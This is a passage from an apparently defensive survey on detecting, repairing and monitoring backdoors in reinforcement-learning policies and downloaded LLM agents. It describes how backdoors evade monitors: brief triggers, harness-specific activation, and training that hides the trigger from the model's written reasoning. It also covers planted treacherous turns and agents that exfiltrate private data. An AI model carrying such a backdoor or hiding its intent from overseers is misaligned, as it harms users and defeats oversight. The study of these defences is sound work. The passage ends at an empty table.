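Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *BIRD*, cover patches as well as opponents' moves. Their search relies on a side effect of the attacker's training. The attacker gives extra reward for the harmful action when the trigger is present, so the value network learns to expect a high return there. The trigger should therefore be the change to the observation that raises this false expectation most. In simplified form, the search looks for the change Δ that maximises

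average of Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − λ₁ · size(Δ) − λ₂ · roughness(Δ)

The average is over clean observations s, and Q is the return that the value network predicts for the policy's action. Size is the sum of all pixel changes, and roughness measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. These two terms make the search favour small, compact patches over scattered specks, which are more likely to be noise.

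A pattern that raises the prediction is not necessarily a trigger, because it may really help the agent. The tester therefore runs the policy with and without Δ and compares the returns from the environment:

φ = (return with Δ − return without Δ) / largest possible difference

A clean policy's value network learned from genuine rewards, so a pattern that raises its prediction should help the agent or make no difference. In a backdoored policy, the trigger raises the prediction but the actual return collapses. Chen, Guo and colleagues call a policy backdoored if φ, the change in return divided by the largest possible difference, is −0.9 or lower. In their Breakout tests, the real trigger reduced the average return from 298 to 8, which gives a φ of −0.97 if the largest possible difference is 298.

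They trained five backdoored and five clean policies for each of nine attack scenarios. Four were Atari games with a 3 × 3 patch that made the agent act randomly. Three were contests between simulated bodies with an opponent's moves as the trigger, and two used teams of agents in a combat game, trained with methods called QMIX and COMA. They report detection as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + missed + false alarms)

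The score was 1.0 for the COMA teams and 0.909 for Q*bert, which means the method caught all five backdoored Q*bert policies and raised one false alarm. For You Shall Not Pass it was 0.667, which a tester would also get by calling all ten policies backdoored. *PolicyCleanse* reports perfect detection in that game, so a search designed for opponents' moves seems to work better there than a general one.

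When the researchers changed the shape, size or training frequency of the trigger in Space Invaders, the F1 score stayed between 0.833 and 1.0, or at most two mistakes among ten policies. They also tried judging policies by the size of the pattern found, as defences for classifiers do, but even with the best threshold the F1 score was 0.571 on Q*bert and 0.347 on the COMA teams. Small patterns that disrupt a network are also common in clean policies, so finding one is weak evidence that someone planted it.

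The threshold of −0.9 is fixed in advance, so a user with a single policy could apply it. But it is meant for a policy that is nearly optimal in the clean environment, and the researchers say weaker policies need a different threshold. The method also requires a value network, which a publisher can leave out or replace with one from a clean policy. Chen, Guo and colleagues discuss both cases as extensions. Their tests predate SleeperNets, whose rewards don't follow the pattern the search relies on, so the good results may not apply to it.

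### Repairing the policy

The pattern a search finds is rarely identical to the trigger, so retraining the policy to ignore that pattern may leave the real trigger working. Chen, Guo and colleagues retrained Q*bert policies this way, and the policies still scored zero when the real trigger appeared.

BIRD solves this by resetting part of the network first. The pattern and the real trigger tend to activate many of the same neurons, even when they look different. BIRD sets the weights of the 10 to 30 most active neurons to zero, then retrains the whole network on genuine rewards, with the pattern present some of the time. A penalty keeps the policy's behaviour on clean observations close to what it was before. With this reset, the Q*bert policies scored 12,694 under the real trigger.

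The table shows averages over the five backdoored policies in each scenario. The Atari results are returns, and the others are win rates.

| Scenario | Before repair, no trigger | Before repair, trigger | After repair, no trigger | After repair, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 320 | 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 529 | 543 |
| Q*bert | 13,488 | 150 | 13,389 | 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 1,741 | 1,686 |
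| Combat teams (QMIX) | 74.4% | 6.5% | 70.2% | 70.9% |
| Combat teams (COMA) | 93.0% | 1.3% | 89.2% | 90.7% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 48.2% | 46.7% |
| Sumo | 28.9% | 11.2% | 27.2% | 25.1% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% | 22.5% | 44.2% | 43.1% |

The repaired policies performed almost as well with the trigger as without it. The repair somewhat reduced clean performance, most clearly on Space Invaders, where the return fell by 13%. A user who repaired a policy that had no backdoor would risk a similar loss with no benefit.

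The simplest repair, further training in a clean environment, raised the Breakout policies' score with the trigger only from 8 to 10.6. The projection filter of Bharti and colleagues raised it to about 140, but greatly reduced the score without the trigger, to about the same level.

*BehaviorGuard* proposes a rival defence, so its developers had no reason to overstate BIRD's performance. In their tests, BIRD's repaired policies averaged 404 on Breakout with triggers and 478 without, compared with 445 for the original policy. In Run to Goal, their win rates were 42.4% with triggers and 44.4% without, compared with 49.9% for the original.

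*PolicyCleanse* repairs a backdoored agent using recordings of games it lost to the trigger moves. It replaces the agent's actions in those recordings with the best ones it can find by playing on from the same positions, then trains the agent to imitate the corrected recordings along with normal ones. This raised win rates by at least 3% more than the further training that Wang and colleagues had tried on their own backdoored agents. In Run to Goal with ants, however, performance fell once there were more than 1,000 corrected recordings.

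*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues) looks for the trigger with explanation techniques, which estimate which parts of an observation a policy's decisions depend on. It then retrains the policy to remove the trigger's effect. The paper offers a theoretical argument that this retraining improves a backdoored agent's performance when the trigger is present.

The most serious counter-evidence comes from policies whose weights an attacker has edited with InfrectroRL. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues applied both BIRD and SHINE to backdoored Pong policies. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. After repair with either method, the policies with a TrojDRL backdoor scored about 20, but the InfrectroRL policies still scored about −20, losing nearly every point. The recovery rates in the table above therefore apply to backdoors that an attacker has trained in, but a user cannot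 tell from the file how the publisher made the policy.

Reese and colleagues reach a similar view, based mostly on other kinds of model, in the final report of the TrojAI programme. They call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tested could reduce the threat, but a defender could never be certain that nothing was left.

### Reading the weights and activations

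Weight analysis examines a policy's weights without running the policy. A detector computes statistics from the weights of many models, some with backdoors and some without, and learns which values are typical of each group. It then computes the same statistics for a new model to see which group it resembles. According to Reese and colleagues, such detectors are fast and work best on small models when a reference set is available. In large models, the backdoor's statistical traces become too faint to detect.

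They describe trigger inversion as more powerful than weight analysis but much slower, and as arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, especially as the models grew. Most policies in reinforcement-learning research are small, which favours weight analysis for now.

Detection also depends on the weights a model started from. The programme's early image classifiers each started from different random weights, so even two clean models ended up with very different weights. Later, the team planted backdoors in models that were already trained, which changed the weights only slightly and in some ways made detection easier. A user who knows which public checkpoint a policy came from may benefit in the same way.

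Activation analysis involves running the policy and looking for unusual activations. Vyas and colleagues, mentioned earlier, trained one clean and one backdoored agent on a lava grid, with a cross of lava squares as the trigger. Both reached the goal in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. They then compared the activations of 256 neurons when the agent could see the goal with those when it could see the trigger, and found the differences statistically significant.

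They next trained nine simple classifiers on the activations of 64 neurons during 10,000 clean episodes. The best one detected 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms in 3% of clean ones. A user could not be sure of matching this, because she would have no triggered episodes on which to compare the nine classifiers. She would also get about three false alarms a day from a robot that completes 100 episodes daily.

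The activation-based method detects a trigger when it appears, so it works while the policy is in use. It cannot show beforehand that a policy has no backdoor, because the trigger never appears in the user's clean test runs. To use activations before deployment, the user would have to combine them with a search for candidate triggers, much as BIRD does when it chooses which neurons to reset.

### The TrojAI reinforcement-learning rounds

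IARPA's TrojAI programme provides the largest test of inspection. Its evaluators built 19,264 models for the competitions, about half of them with backdoors, and 1,912 of the models were reinforcement-learning policies. The policies belonged to four rounds:

| Round | Trigger | Models built | Models in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (July 2023) | A change to every number in the agent's view | 714 | 238 |
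| Randomized Lava World (August 2023) | A cross of five lava squares | 814 | 296 |
| Colorful Memory (September 2024) | A pattern of colours on the walls | 144 | 48 |
| Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) | Bystanders moving in formation | 240 | 80 |

Agents in the first three rounds moved through simple grids and saw only the 7 × 7 squares in front of them. In LavaWorld, they earned

reward = 1 − 0.9 · t/T

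for reaching the goal at step t of a maximum of T, so faster routes paid more. The trigger multiplied every number in the agent's view by one constant and added another. When it was present, the agent earned its reward by walking into lava instead. Reese and colleagues found that each combination of task and trigger had its own best ratio of clean to triggered training data.

The later rounds used triggers that can occur within the environment. In Randomized Lava World, once the agent had seen the cross, the altered reward applied for the rest of the episode. In Colorful Memory, the agent had to remember an object from the first room and choose the corridor that led to a matching one. The coloured walls were out of sight by the end of the corridor, so the agent also had to remember whether it had seen the trigger. The team expected agents with memory to be harder to inspect.

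Safety Gymnasium was the most realistic of the four. A wheeled robot used a simulated laser scanner to find a target and avoid an obstacle while several cubes moved at random. When the cubes flanked or followed the robot in a particular formation, it drove at the obstacle. Reese and colleagues compare this to bystanders waiting to activate a hidden behaviour in an autonomous machine.

The programme had mixed results with two further ideas. One was the treacherous turn, philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an agent that behaves well until its human overseers can no longer stop it. The team built simple environments in which the rewards favoured such a turn and a signal or a second agent acted as the overseer. No agent developed the behaviour by itself, but the team could easily plant it by altering the training data or having an agent imitate examples. A malicious publisher could therefore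 plant delayed misbehaviour in a policy.

The other idea was to hide backdoors in groups of agents, which might divide the harmful behaviour among themselves or help each other conceal it. This work ended early because of other obligations, and it succeeded mainly with the pursuer in Pursuit that Ashcraft and Karra had retrained. None of the competition's four rounds tested detectors on groups of agents.

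The competitors never saw the test models. They submitted programs, which the evaluators ran on machines without network access. This ruled out manual inspection and last-minute tuning, so the results are more credible than those from researchers testing their own detectors.

The main measure was ROC-AUC, another name for the AUROC used earlier. A detector gives each policy a score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which a policy counts as backdoored. A lower threshold catches more backdoored policies but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoored policies caught against the share of clean policies wrongly flagged, at every threshold. ROC-AUC is the area under this curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

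In the August 2023 round, 19 detectors from five teams met the evaluators' quality threshold. Their average ROC-AUC on the 296 test models was 0.989, with team averages from 0.961 to 0.999. In Colorful Memory, 17 detectors qualified, with team averages from 0.923 to 0.981. In Safety Gymnasium, 8 qualified, with team averages from 0.932 to 0.999. Reese and colleagues did not include the first LavaWorld round in their analysis of detection results.

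In Safety Gymnasium, the detectors were again less accurate on policies that performed well. They classified 94% of policies correctly when the success rate without a trigger was below 98.5%, but only 84% when it was higher. They also made more mistakes on deeper and narrower networks, which a publisher is free to choose.

### One unfamiliar policy and no examples

A user who has downloaded a single policy is in a much weaker position than the competitors in the August 2023 round, who had 222 training models for the same task. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the public record of that training set, reports that a known percentage of the models contained a known trigger. To build a similar reference set, the user would have to train far more policies than the one she needs.

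A high ROC-AUC is also less useful for a single policy than for a collection, because it measures only how well the detector ranks policies, and a user with one policy has nothing to rank it against. The evaluators also calculated cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a detector gives to the right answer. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.69. In the August 2023 round, the six qualifying detectors from the team Perspecta had an average ROC-AUC of 0.999 but a cross-entropy of 0.448, which is what a detector would score if it gave the right answer a probability of 64% every time.

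The chance that a flagged policy is backdoored also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored policies and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If half of all policies have a backdoor, as was roughly true of TrojAI's models, a flagged policy has a 95% chance of being backdoored. If only one in 1,000 publicly available policies has a backdoor, the chance falls to about 2%. The user would then have to treat a flag as a reason to inspect the policy more closely, and most flagged policies would turn out to be clean.

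False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often reacted to ordinary errors, and Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop weaknesses that behave like backdoors, which they call "natural Trojans". For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit either a natural Trojan or a planted backdoor, so the difference may not matter much when deciding whether to deploy a policy, but it does matter when deciding whether to trust the publisher with anything else.

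The teams had to adapt their techniques to each new domain, so users should not expect a detector trained on lava grids to work on a driving policy.

*PolicyCleanse* and BIRD are closer to the user's situation because they examine one policy at a time and need no labelled examples. The evidence for them is narrower, however, because the researchers tested their own methods, BIRD on ten policies per scenario. Each method also assumes something about the trigger or the attacker's training. If either method finds a pattern that ruins the policy's return, the user has good reason to reject the policy, whatever the cause. Finding nothing does not show that the policy is clean, because the trigger may be of a kind the methods do not search for.

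### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better search methods might still miss some backdoors. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers are impossible to detect.

Their black-box result applies to any classifier and uses a digital signature as the trigger. The backdoored model gives the attacker's output only if the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the attacker's secret key. Trigger inversion works only if inputs close to the trigger have some effect, but an almost correct signature has no more effect than a random one. The tester can therefore only guess, and signature schemes are designed to make a correct guess practically impossible. The proof assumes that forging a signature is infeasible, as does much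 of internet security.

Someone who downloads a policy also has the weights, and the black-box proof does not establish that the signature check is invisible there. The white-box result covers a tester who has both the weights and the training data, but only for certain learning algorithms, in which the model computes random features of the input and learns how to combine them. The attacker uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Most of the policies described here are deep networks that learn their own features, so the white-box result does not cover them.

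Both results concern supervised learning. The black-box argument should extend to a policy without memory that chooses from a fixed list of actions, because such a policy also assigns one of several outputs to each input. A policy that controls a robot's joints with continuous forces, or one that remembers earlier observations, would need a separate proof.

The attacker would also have to put exact values into the observation, so they would probably need control of the image feed, as with InfrectroRL. The observation must be large enough to hold a signature. An Atari image has plenty of room, but the three numbers that describe a pendulum are probably too few.

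It may be possible to disable a backdoor even if it is undetectable. For example, slight random changes to the input pixels might corrupt a signature hidden in their exact values, although an attacker who expected this could try to make the signature more robust.

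## Monitoring a policy while it runs

Because an inspection can miss a backdoor, a cautious user may want to keep watching a policy after deployment. Three defences published in May and June 2026 do this without retraining the policy. Unlike a filter that projects observations onto a safe subspace, they leave the observations unchanged and look for suspicious behaviour. They differ in what the user must have:

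| Defence | What the user must see of the policy | What else the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | The probability of every action | Records of trigger-free runs |
| PolicyGuard | The chosen actions | A clean environment and 20,000 recorded episodes with their rewards |
| Plan2Cleanse | The chosen actions | A simulator that can start from the current situation, and a measure of failure such as the reward |

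None of them needs the policy's weights. By contrast, *TMT* (2026), a monitor for robot policies that follow written instructions, also reads the network's internal representations.

### Changes in the policy's behaviour

*BehaviorGuard* relies on the idea that a triggered policy spreads probability over its actions in an unusual way. From trigger-free runs, the user calculates the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the policy gives to each action k. After deployment, the monitor calculates a drift score at every step:

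drift = ½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k. Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, and each has an average probability of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 4.

The score does not depend on what the agent observes, so the monitor can miss a wrong action if the policy often takes the same action with the same confidence elsewhere. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.99 on half of the steps and right with probability 0.99 on the other half. Every normal step then has a score of 1. If a trigger makes the policy go left when it should go right, that step also has a score of 1.

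A step counts as suspicious if its score is higher than 95% of trigger-free scores. After five suspicious steps in a row, the monitor starts replacing the policy's action half of the time. The replacement is the most common action at the same time step in the trigger-free runs. It depends only on the time step, so a car might steer left at step 500 because earlier drives reached a bend at that step.

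By design, about 5% of trigger-free steps are suspicious. If steps were independent, all five steps in a given run of five would be suspicious about once in 3.2 million cases. In practice, an unusual situation usually lasts several steps, so false alarms will be more common.

The table shows average returns for the Atari games and win rates for the others.

| Task | No trigger, undefended | Trigger, undefended | No trigger, defended | Trigger, defended |
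|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 33.1 | 465.2 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 114.1 | 775.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,672.8 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | 51.0% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.4% | 49.7% |
| Combat teams (QMIX) | 99.1% | 21.9% | 98.5% | 96.9% |
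| Combat teams (COMA) | 95.1% | 35.7% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

The recovery is almost complete, which is surprising for such a crude correction. On Breakout, the defended policy even scored higher with the trigger than the undefended policy did without it. *BehaviorGuard* attributes results like this to a regularising effect but does not test that explanation.

With several agents, the monitor scores each one and combines the scores. In a team, it can replace every member's actions after an alarm, because one compromised agent can ruin the team's coordination. In a contest, it corrects only the victim. Normal behaviour varies more in contests because it depends on the opponent, so the monitor also tracks how abruptly the pattern of drift scores changes. With this addition, it detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 45% to 52% without it. These figures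 are for whole episodes and do not show how early the alarm came.

In the Atari games, the AUROC was above 0.90. Running 1,000 episodes took 16.22 minutes with the monitor and 13.75 without it, an 18% increase. Recording the trigger-free behaviour took another 18.81 minutes.

*BehaviorGuard* reports that backdoored policies behave slightly differently from clean ones even when no trigger is present, but a user can see that difference only by comparing the suspect policy with a clean one. If the only records come from the suspect policy, the monitor will treat its peculiarities as normal. The drift formula also needs a fixed list of actions, yet the paper reports results for games like Sumo, in which agents apply continuous forces to their joints. Those results are harder to interpret because the paper also lists continuous actions as future work.

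### Judging individual steps

*PolicyGuard* scores each observation-action pair given what happened earlier in the episode. Unlike the drift score, it can therefore detect when an otherwise ordinary action is unusual in the current situation.

The user first trains a Gaussian process on the suspect policy's clean episodes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a variance, or measure of uncertainty, with each prediction. The model learns to predict an episode's final reward, but the monitor uses only the variance, which grows as a step becomes less like those in the clean episodes.

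With a single example and the simplest form of the model, the variance is

variance = 1 − exp(−d²/γ²)

Here d is the distance between the new step and the example, and γ is a scale that the model learns (not the discount factor). The variance is 0 if the two are identical, 0.63 if d = γ, and 0.98 if d = 2γ. The real model summarises the clean data in hundreds of reference points and measures distance between a neural network's summaries of the steps.

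The network was designed for complete episodes, but a monitor has to judge a step before the episode is over. PolicyGuard therefore joins the episode so far to the endings of recorded clean episodes. It calculates the variance for each artificial episode and averages the middle half of the results, so a few odd endings do not distort the score. Detection was best with more than 64 endings.

*PolicyGuard* proves that triggered steps score higher on average than clean ones, but the proof assumes that triggered steps lie farther from the reference points, which is most of what a user would want to establish. The experiments are better evidence. The average AUROC was 0.856 across three Atari games where the trigger was a patch, and 0.859 across four contests where it was an opponent's moves. STRIP, a defence adapted from image classifiers, did better on the patches, at 0.900, but it needs the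 policy's action probabilities.

PolicyGuard's advantage was clearest against hard-coded backdoors, in which ordinary program code switches from a good policy to a separate, harmful one when the trigger appears. PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.868 when the trigger was a patch and 0.878 when it was an opponent's moves, while STRIP did no better than guessing. Such backdoors are a risk when a publisher supplies a closed program or an online service, because the user cannot read the code.

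Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of clean steps in both. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, that would average about one false alarm per second. PolicyGuard does not choose a replacement action, so there is no figure for recovered return. The paper suggests using a safe default action or a separate repair method. It reports that PolicyGuard adds about 9% less delay than SHINE, which also has to wait for the episode to end.

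### Planning as a search for the trigger

Plan2Cleanse, the method of Chen and colleagues, first looks for triggers in a simulator and later watches for the ones it has found. Both stages use Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play board games. The method builds a tree of possible futures in which the root is the current situation and each branch is a possible move. It repeats four steps:

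1. Follow the most promising branches to the edge of the tree.
2. Add a new move there.
3. Simulate what happens next, up to a set number of steps.
4. Pass the result back up the branches that led to it.

As the search continues, it spends more of its simulations on the branches that have given the best results so far.

A search for a trigger branches over an opponent's moves and scores each move by how much it harms the suspect agent. Suppose the agent loses 1 point immediately after a move and 10 points in the most damaging known continuation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the move's score is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The search passes back the score of the worst continuation rather than the average because a trigger may be a single sequence among thousands of harmless ones.

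A simulated body can move in infinitely many ways, so the search cannot try every move. Some of the time it picks a move at random. Otherwise it picks one that is closer to the best move found so far than to any other it has tried. For example, if moves are numbers between 0 and 1, and the search has tried 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 with the best result at 0.9, this second method picks a number between 0.7 and 1.

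The table shows how often a search of up to 1,000 episodes found a trigger from a given starting situation. In the radio tasks, the policy controlled a simulated mobile network, and the trigger was a sequence of signal measurements from a malicious phone.

| Task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
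| Radio, backdoor responds readily | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Radio, responds sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Radio, responds rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it with different random choices.

During deployment, the defence checks whether the opponent's latest move is close to a known trigger move. If it is, a second tree search tries the suspect policy's own action and random variations of it, simulating a few steps ahead, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted return. The agent returns to its normal policy once the opponent's moves no longer match a known trigger.

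This gives the user a replacement action without a second policy, but only for triggers that the first search has found. The results also varied between tasks:

- **Humanoids.** The win rate under the trigger rose from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the improvement probably comes from planning ahead, which would help any agent.
- **Ants.** The win rate was 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for agents that PolicyCleanse had retrained.
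- **Radio network.** The average data rate stayed above 11.5 gigabytes per second, close to the clean policy's 12.1.
- **Atari.** In shortened games, the defence recovered 95% of the lost score in Pong and 64% in Breakout.

For Atari, the method divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over one at a time. If only one of the squares changes the policy's action when covered, that square gets a vote. The square containing the trigger received 70% to 94% of the votes, depending on the trigger pattern. This works only on images that already contain the trigger, so the user has to record the policy while someone is attacking it.

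Planning takes far more computation than calculating the scores used by either of the other two methods. Each replacement action for a humanoid or ant takes about 2,000 simulated steps. At a hypothetical 10,000 simulated steps per second, this would take 0.2 seconds, too long for a robot that has to act every 0.05 seconds. In the radio task, 50 simulated steps were enough and took 26.1 milliseconds on average. Chen and colleagues say this is well within the time available to such controllers, but it would be too slow for a controller that has to act every 10 milliseconds.

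### Triggers and attackers in the tests

All of the tests took place in simulation. Only *PolicyGuard* tested attackers who knew about the defence.

| Defence | Triggers tested | Did the attacker know about the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| BehaviorGuard | Patches, a patch that moves round the four corners of the screen, textures, opponents' moves, sequences of moves in a team | No |
| PolicyGuard | Patches, opponents' moves | Yes, in three games |
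| Plan2Cleanse | Patches, opponents' moves, a phone's signal measurements | No |

BehaviorGuard recovered 98% of the lost return against the moving patch, 95% against sequences of moves in a team, and all of it when the attacker had kept rewards within their normal range during training. BIRD and SHINE recovered between 64% and 88% in these three tests. The BehaviorGuard paper leaves to future work the case of an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift score low.

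*PolicyGuard* tested its monitor in two contests against harmful actions designed to look normal. These were the victim's ordinary actions with noise added until the variance matched that of clean play. The victim learned the backdoor only when triggered episodes made up more than 40% of training, twice the usual share. Above that level, clean performance fell sharply and the variance rose well above normal.

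In Breakout, a patch adjusted to keep the variance low reduced the monitor's AUROC only from 0.869 to 0.837. However, the patch was tuned to an earlier version of the monitor and tested against an updated one.

These results are encouraging, but the defence's developers designed the attacks it was tested against. A publisher could try others, such as choosing harmful actions that already occur in similar situations.

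### How much delay an agent can survive

If a monitor needs several suspicious steps before it raises an alarm, the policy will already have taken some wrong actions by then. Whether this delay matters depends on the time to failure, which Kiourti and colleagues define as the number of triggered steps before a catastrophe.

Let N be the time to failure, k the number of triggered steps needed for an alarm, and b the number of further steps before the fallback takes effect. If the alarm blocks the action on step k, the agent has already taken k − 1 wrong actions. The defence prevents the catastrophe if

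(k − 1) + b < N

The following numbers are invented. Both machines make ten decisions a second, and the alarm needs five triggered steps.

| | N | Wrong actions before the alarm | Steps needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot driving towards a shelf | 20 | 4 | 8 | Stops with 8 steps to spare |
| Robot arm holding a glass over a hard floor | 1 | 4 | 0 | Drops the glass on the first step |

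The same monitor protects the first robot but not the arm, because the alarm has to come on the first triggered step, before the arm carries out the action. The alarm must come equally early at the fork in the toy task.

Requiring fewer steps leads to more false alarms. The next table uses PolicyGuard's results for Q-Incept in Pong: a 75.3% detection rate and a 10.1% false-alarm rate, rounded to 10%. It assumes ten decisions a second and, optimistically, independent errors.

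| Flagged steps in a row needed | Chance of an alarm at the earliest possible step | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 1 second |
| 3 | 43% | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 24% | 3 hours |

There may be more time to act in practice. *PolicyGuard* finds that backdoored agents typically fail only after at least 7 wrong steps in a row in Atari games, and at least 10 in the contests. It tests its monitor only on the first four steps after the trigger, when there is still time to act. A monitor that watched rewards would be slower, since *PolicyCleanse* has to wait roughly 40 steps.

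Attackers can shorten the time to failure. Wang and colleagues trained agents to lose in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. In *Don't Watch Me* (2022), an attack on a simulated self-driving car counted as successful only if the car crashed within a set time after the trigger.

An attacker can also avoid the alarm by showing the trigger too briefly to set it off. If the backdoor acts only while the trigger is visible, four triggered steps will never set off a five-step alarm. The papers on the three defences report no tests against triggers shown as sparingly as those Cui and colleagues used in Breakout.

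A late alarm is still useful if the damage builds up slowly and the system can recover. In Yu and colleagues' simulated job scheduler, rewards and response times soon returned to normal after an attack. A second attack shortly after the first did more harm because the scheduler had not yet recovered. Stopping an attack early would therefore reduce delays for later jobs.

### What to do after an alarm

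A user without a second good policy has three main options:

- **Stop the agent.** This suits a slow robot on level ground. A drone would fall, and a car that stopped in a motorway lane could cause a collision.
- **Hand over to a simple controller.** A car could follow its lane and slow down, and a radio network could connect each phone to the station with the strongest signal. Such a controller has no backdoor, but a false sensor reading can still mislead it if it uses the same sensor.
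- **Ask a person.** This works for an agent that trades once a day. A robot making ten decisions a second would make 50 more while someone took five seconds to respond.

Operators can also combine these options. A warehouse robot could stop and wait for a person to check what is in front of its camera. But if a false alarm stops the robot for ten seconds every two minutes, it loses about 8% of its working time.

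Stopping can also be the attacker's goal. In the Breakout experiment by Bharti and colleagues, the triggered policy stood still, and stopping was one of the manoeuvres that researchers trained into the TurtleBot3. A monitor that stops every robot when it detects a patch would let a competitor halt a warehouse. The competitor may not even need a backdoor, because any object strange enough to set off the monitor would have the same effect.

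In such cases, the fallback has to keep the essential part of the task going. For example, a delivery robot could continue slowly along a fixed route, and a network controller could return to its previous settings. Before deployment, the user should choose this fallback and test it with the policy switched off, because an alarm may leave less than a second to act.

The user also has to decide when the policy may take over again. If it resumes as soon as the score falls, a patch that stays on the floor can trigger the backdoor again on the next pass. Keeping the fallback running until someone has looked at the recorded observations is safer, since they may show what set off the alarm. If the cause was a planted trigger, the user should stop using the policy, because it may respond to other triggers.

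## Backdoors in downloaded language-model and robot agents

A language model becomes a policy once it can call tools, for example to open a web page, change a customer's order or run a command. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes such an agent in the usual terms of reinforcement learning, with web pages or tools' replies as observations and tool calls or browser steps as actions.

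The model runs inside a harness, which is the program that passes it information and carries out its tool calls. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, set out the loop for coding agents:

1. The harness gives the model a context, cₖ, which contains the instructions, a list of tools and everything that has happened so far.
2. The model picks an action, aₖ = f(cₖ), which is either a tool call or a final answer.
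3. If the action is a tool call, the harness runs it and receives a result, oₖ.
4. The harness adds aₖ and oₖ to the context, and the loop repeats.

The agent's context serves as its memory, so a trigger it read early in a task can still affect what it does later.

People already download these policies. According to Syros and colleagues, users of coding agents can swap in models that strangers have adapted and published, and there is no established procedure for certifying that such a model has no backdoor. Companies also build on other people's models. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor made by further training Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights. Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor, but Cursor would have inherited one if it did.

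### What carries over from small policies

Boisvert and colleagues define the backdoored agent as two policies in one, much as Wang and colleagues did in *BACKDOORL*.

Clean tests are also about as uninformative as they are for Atari agents. Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in two models with roughly 4 and 9 billion weights. In 11 of 12 set-ups, the models never took the harmful action without the trigger, and in the twelfth they did so in 5% of trials. After extra training, the smaller backdoored model scored 35.6% on a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original, but the same training might have improved the original just as much. In the other three comparisons, the backdoored models scored 2 to 7 points below the originals. A user could notice such a gap by testing both models, since the original is public.

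A backdoor can also depend on the harness in which the model runs. Syros and colleagues trained one version to act on the trigger only if the harness offered a particular tool. In the intended harness, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger one. It never succeeded without that tool or in a different harness. A user who tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore miss the backdoor even if her tests include the trigger.

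Three things are different:

- Triggers can be ordinary language. In experiments by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, they included the name of a town, a formal style of writing and the use of French. An attacker can put such a trigger on a web page or in a public code file without touching the user's system.
- The space of possible inputs is far larger. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, and a context can hold thousands of words. A filter that removed everything unfamiliar would also remove much of what the agent needs to read.
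- Some safeguards can sit outside the model. The harness can block network access or ask a person before it runs a command, whatever caused the model to request it. Syros and colleagues point out that the agent's privileges are the only limit on the damage.

A model's written reasoning may offer another safeguard. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and the models in *Kerkoporta* had learned to mention the trigger there, so a user who logged the reasoning could have spotted the backdoor. When Syros and colleagues left these mentions out of the training examples, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar code repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0% for the larger one. But on familiar tasks, the attack still succeeded 60.9% of the time with the larger model, so a model that doesn't mention a trigger may still be backdoored.

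### Three routes into an agent

Boisvert and colleagues tested agents on τ-Bench, where the agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline, and on WebArena-Lite, where it carries out 165 tasks on websites. The attacker wanted the agent to send private information about the user or the task to an outside server. The study defines the attack success rate as the share of tasks in which the agent did this, rather than the share of triggered steps.

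All the backdoors entered through supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to reproduce recorded examples of good work. The attacker had three possible routes:

| Route | What the attacker supplies | Poisoned share of the examples | Success, τ-Bench | Success, WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
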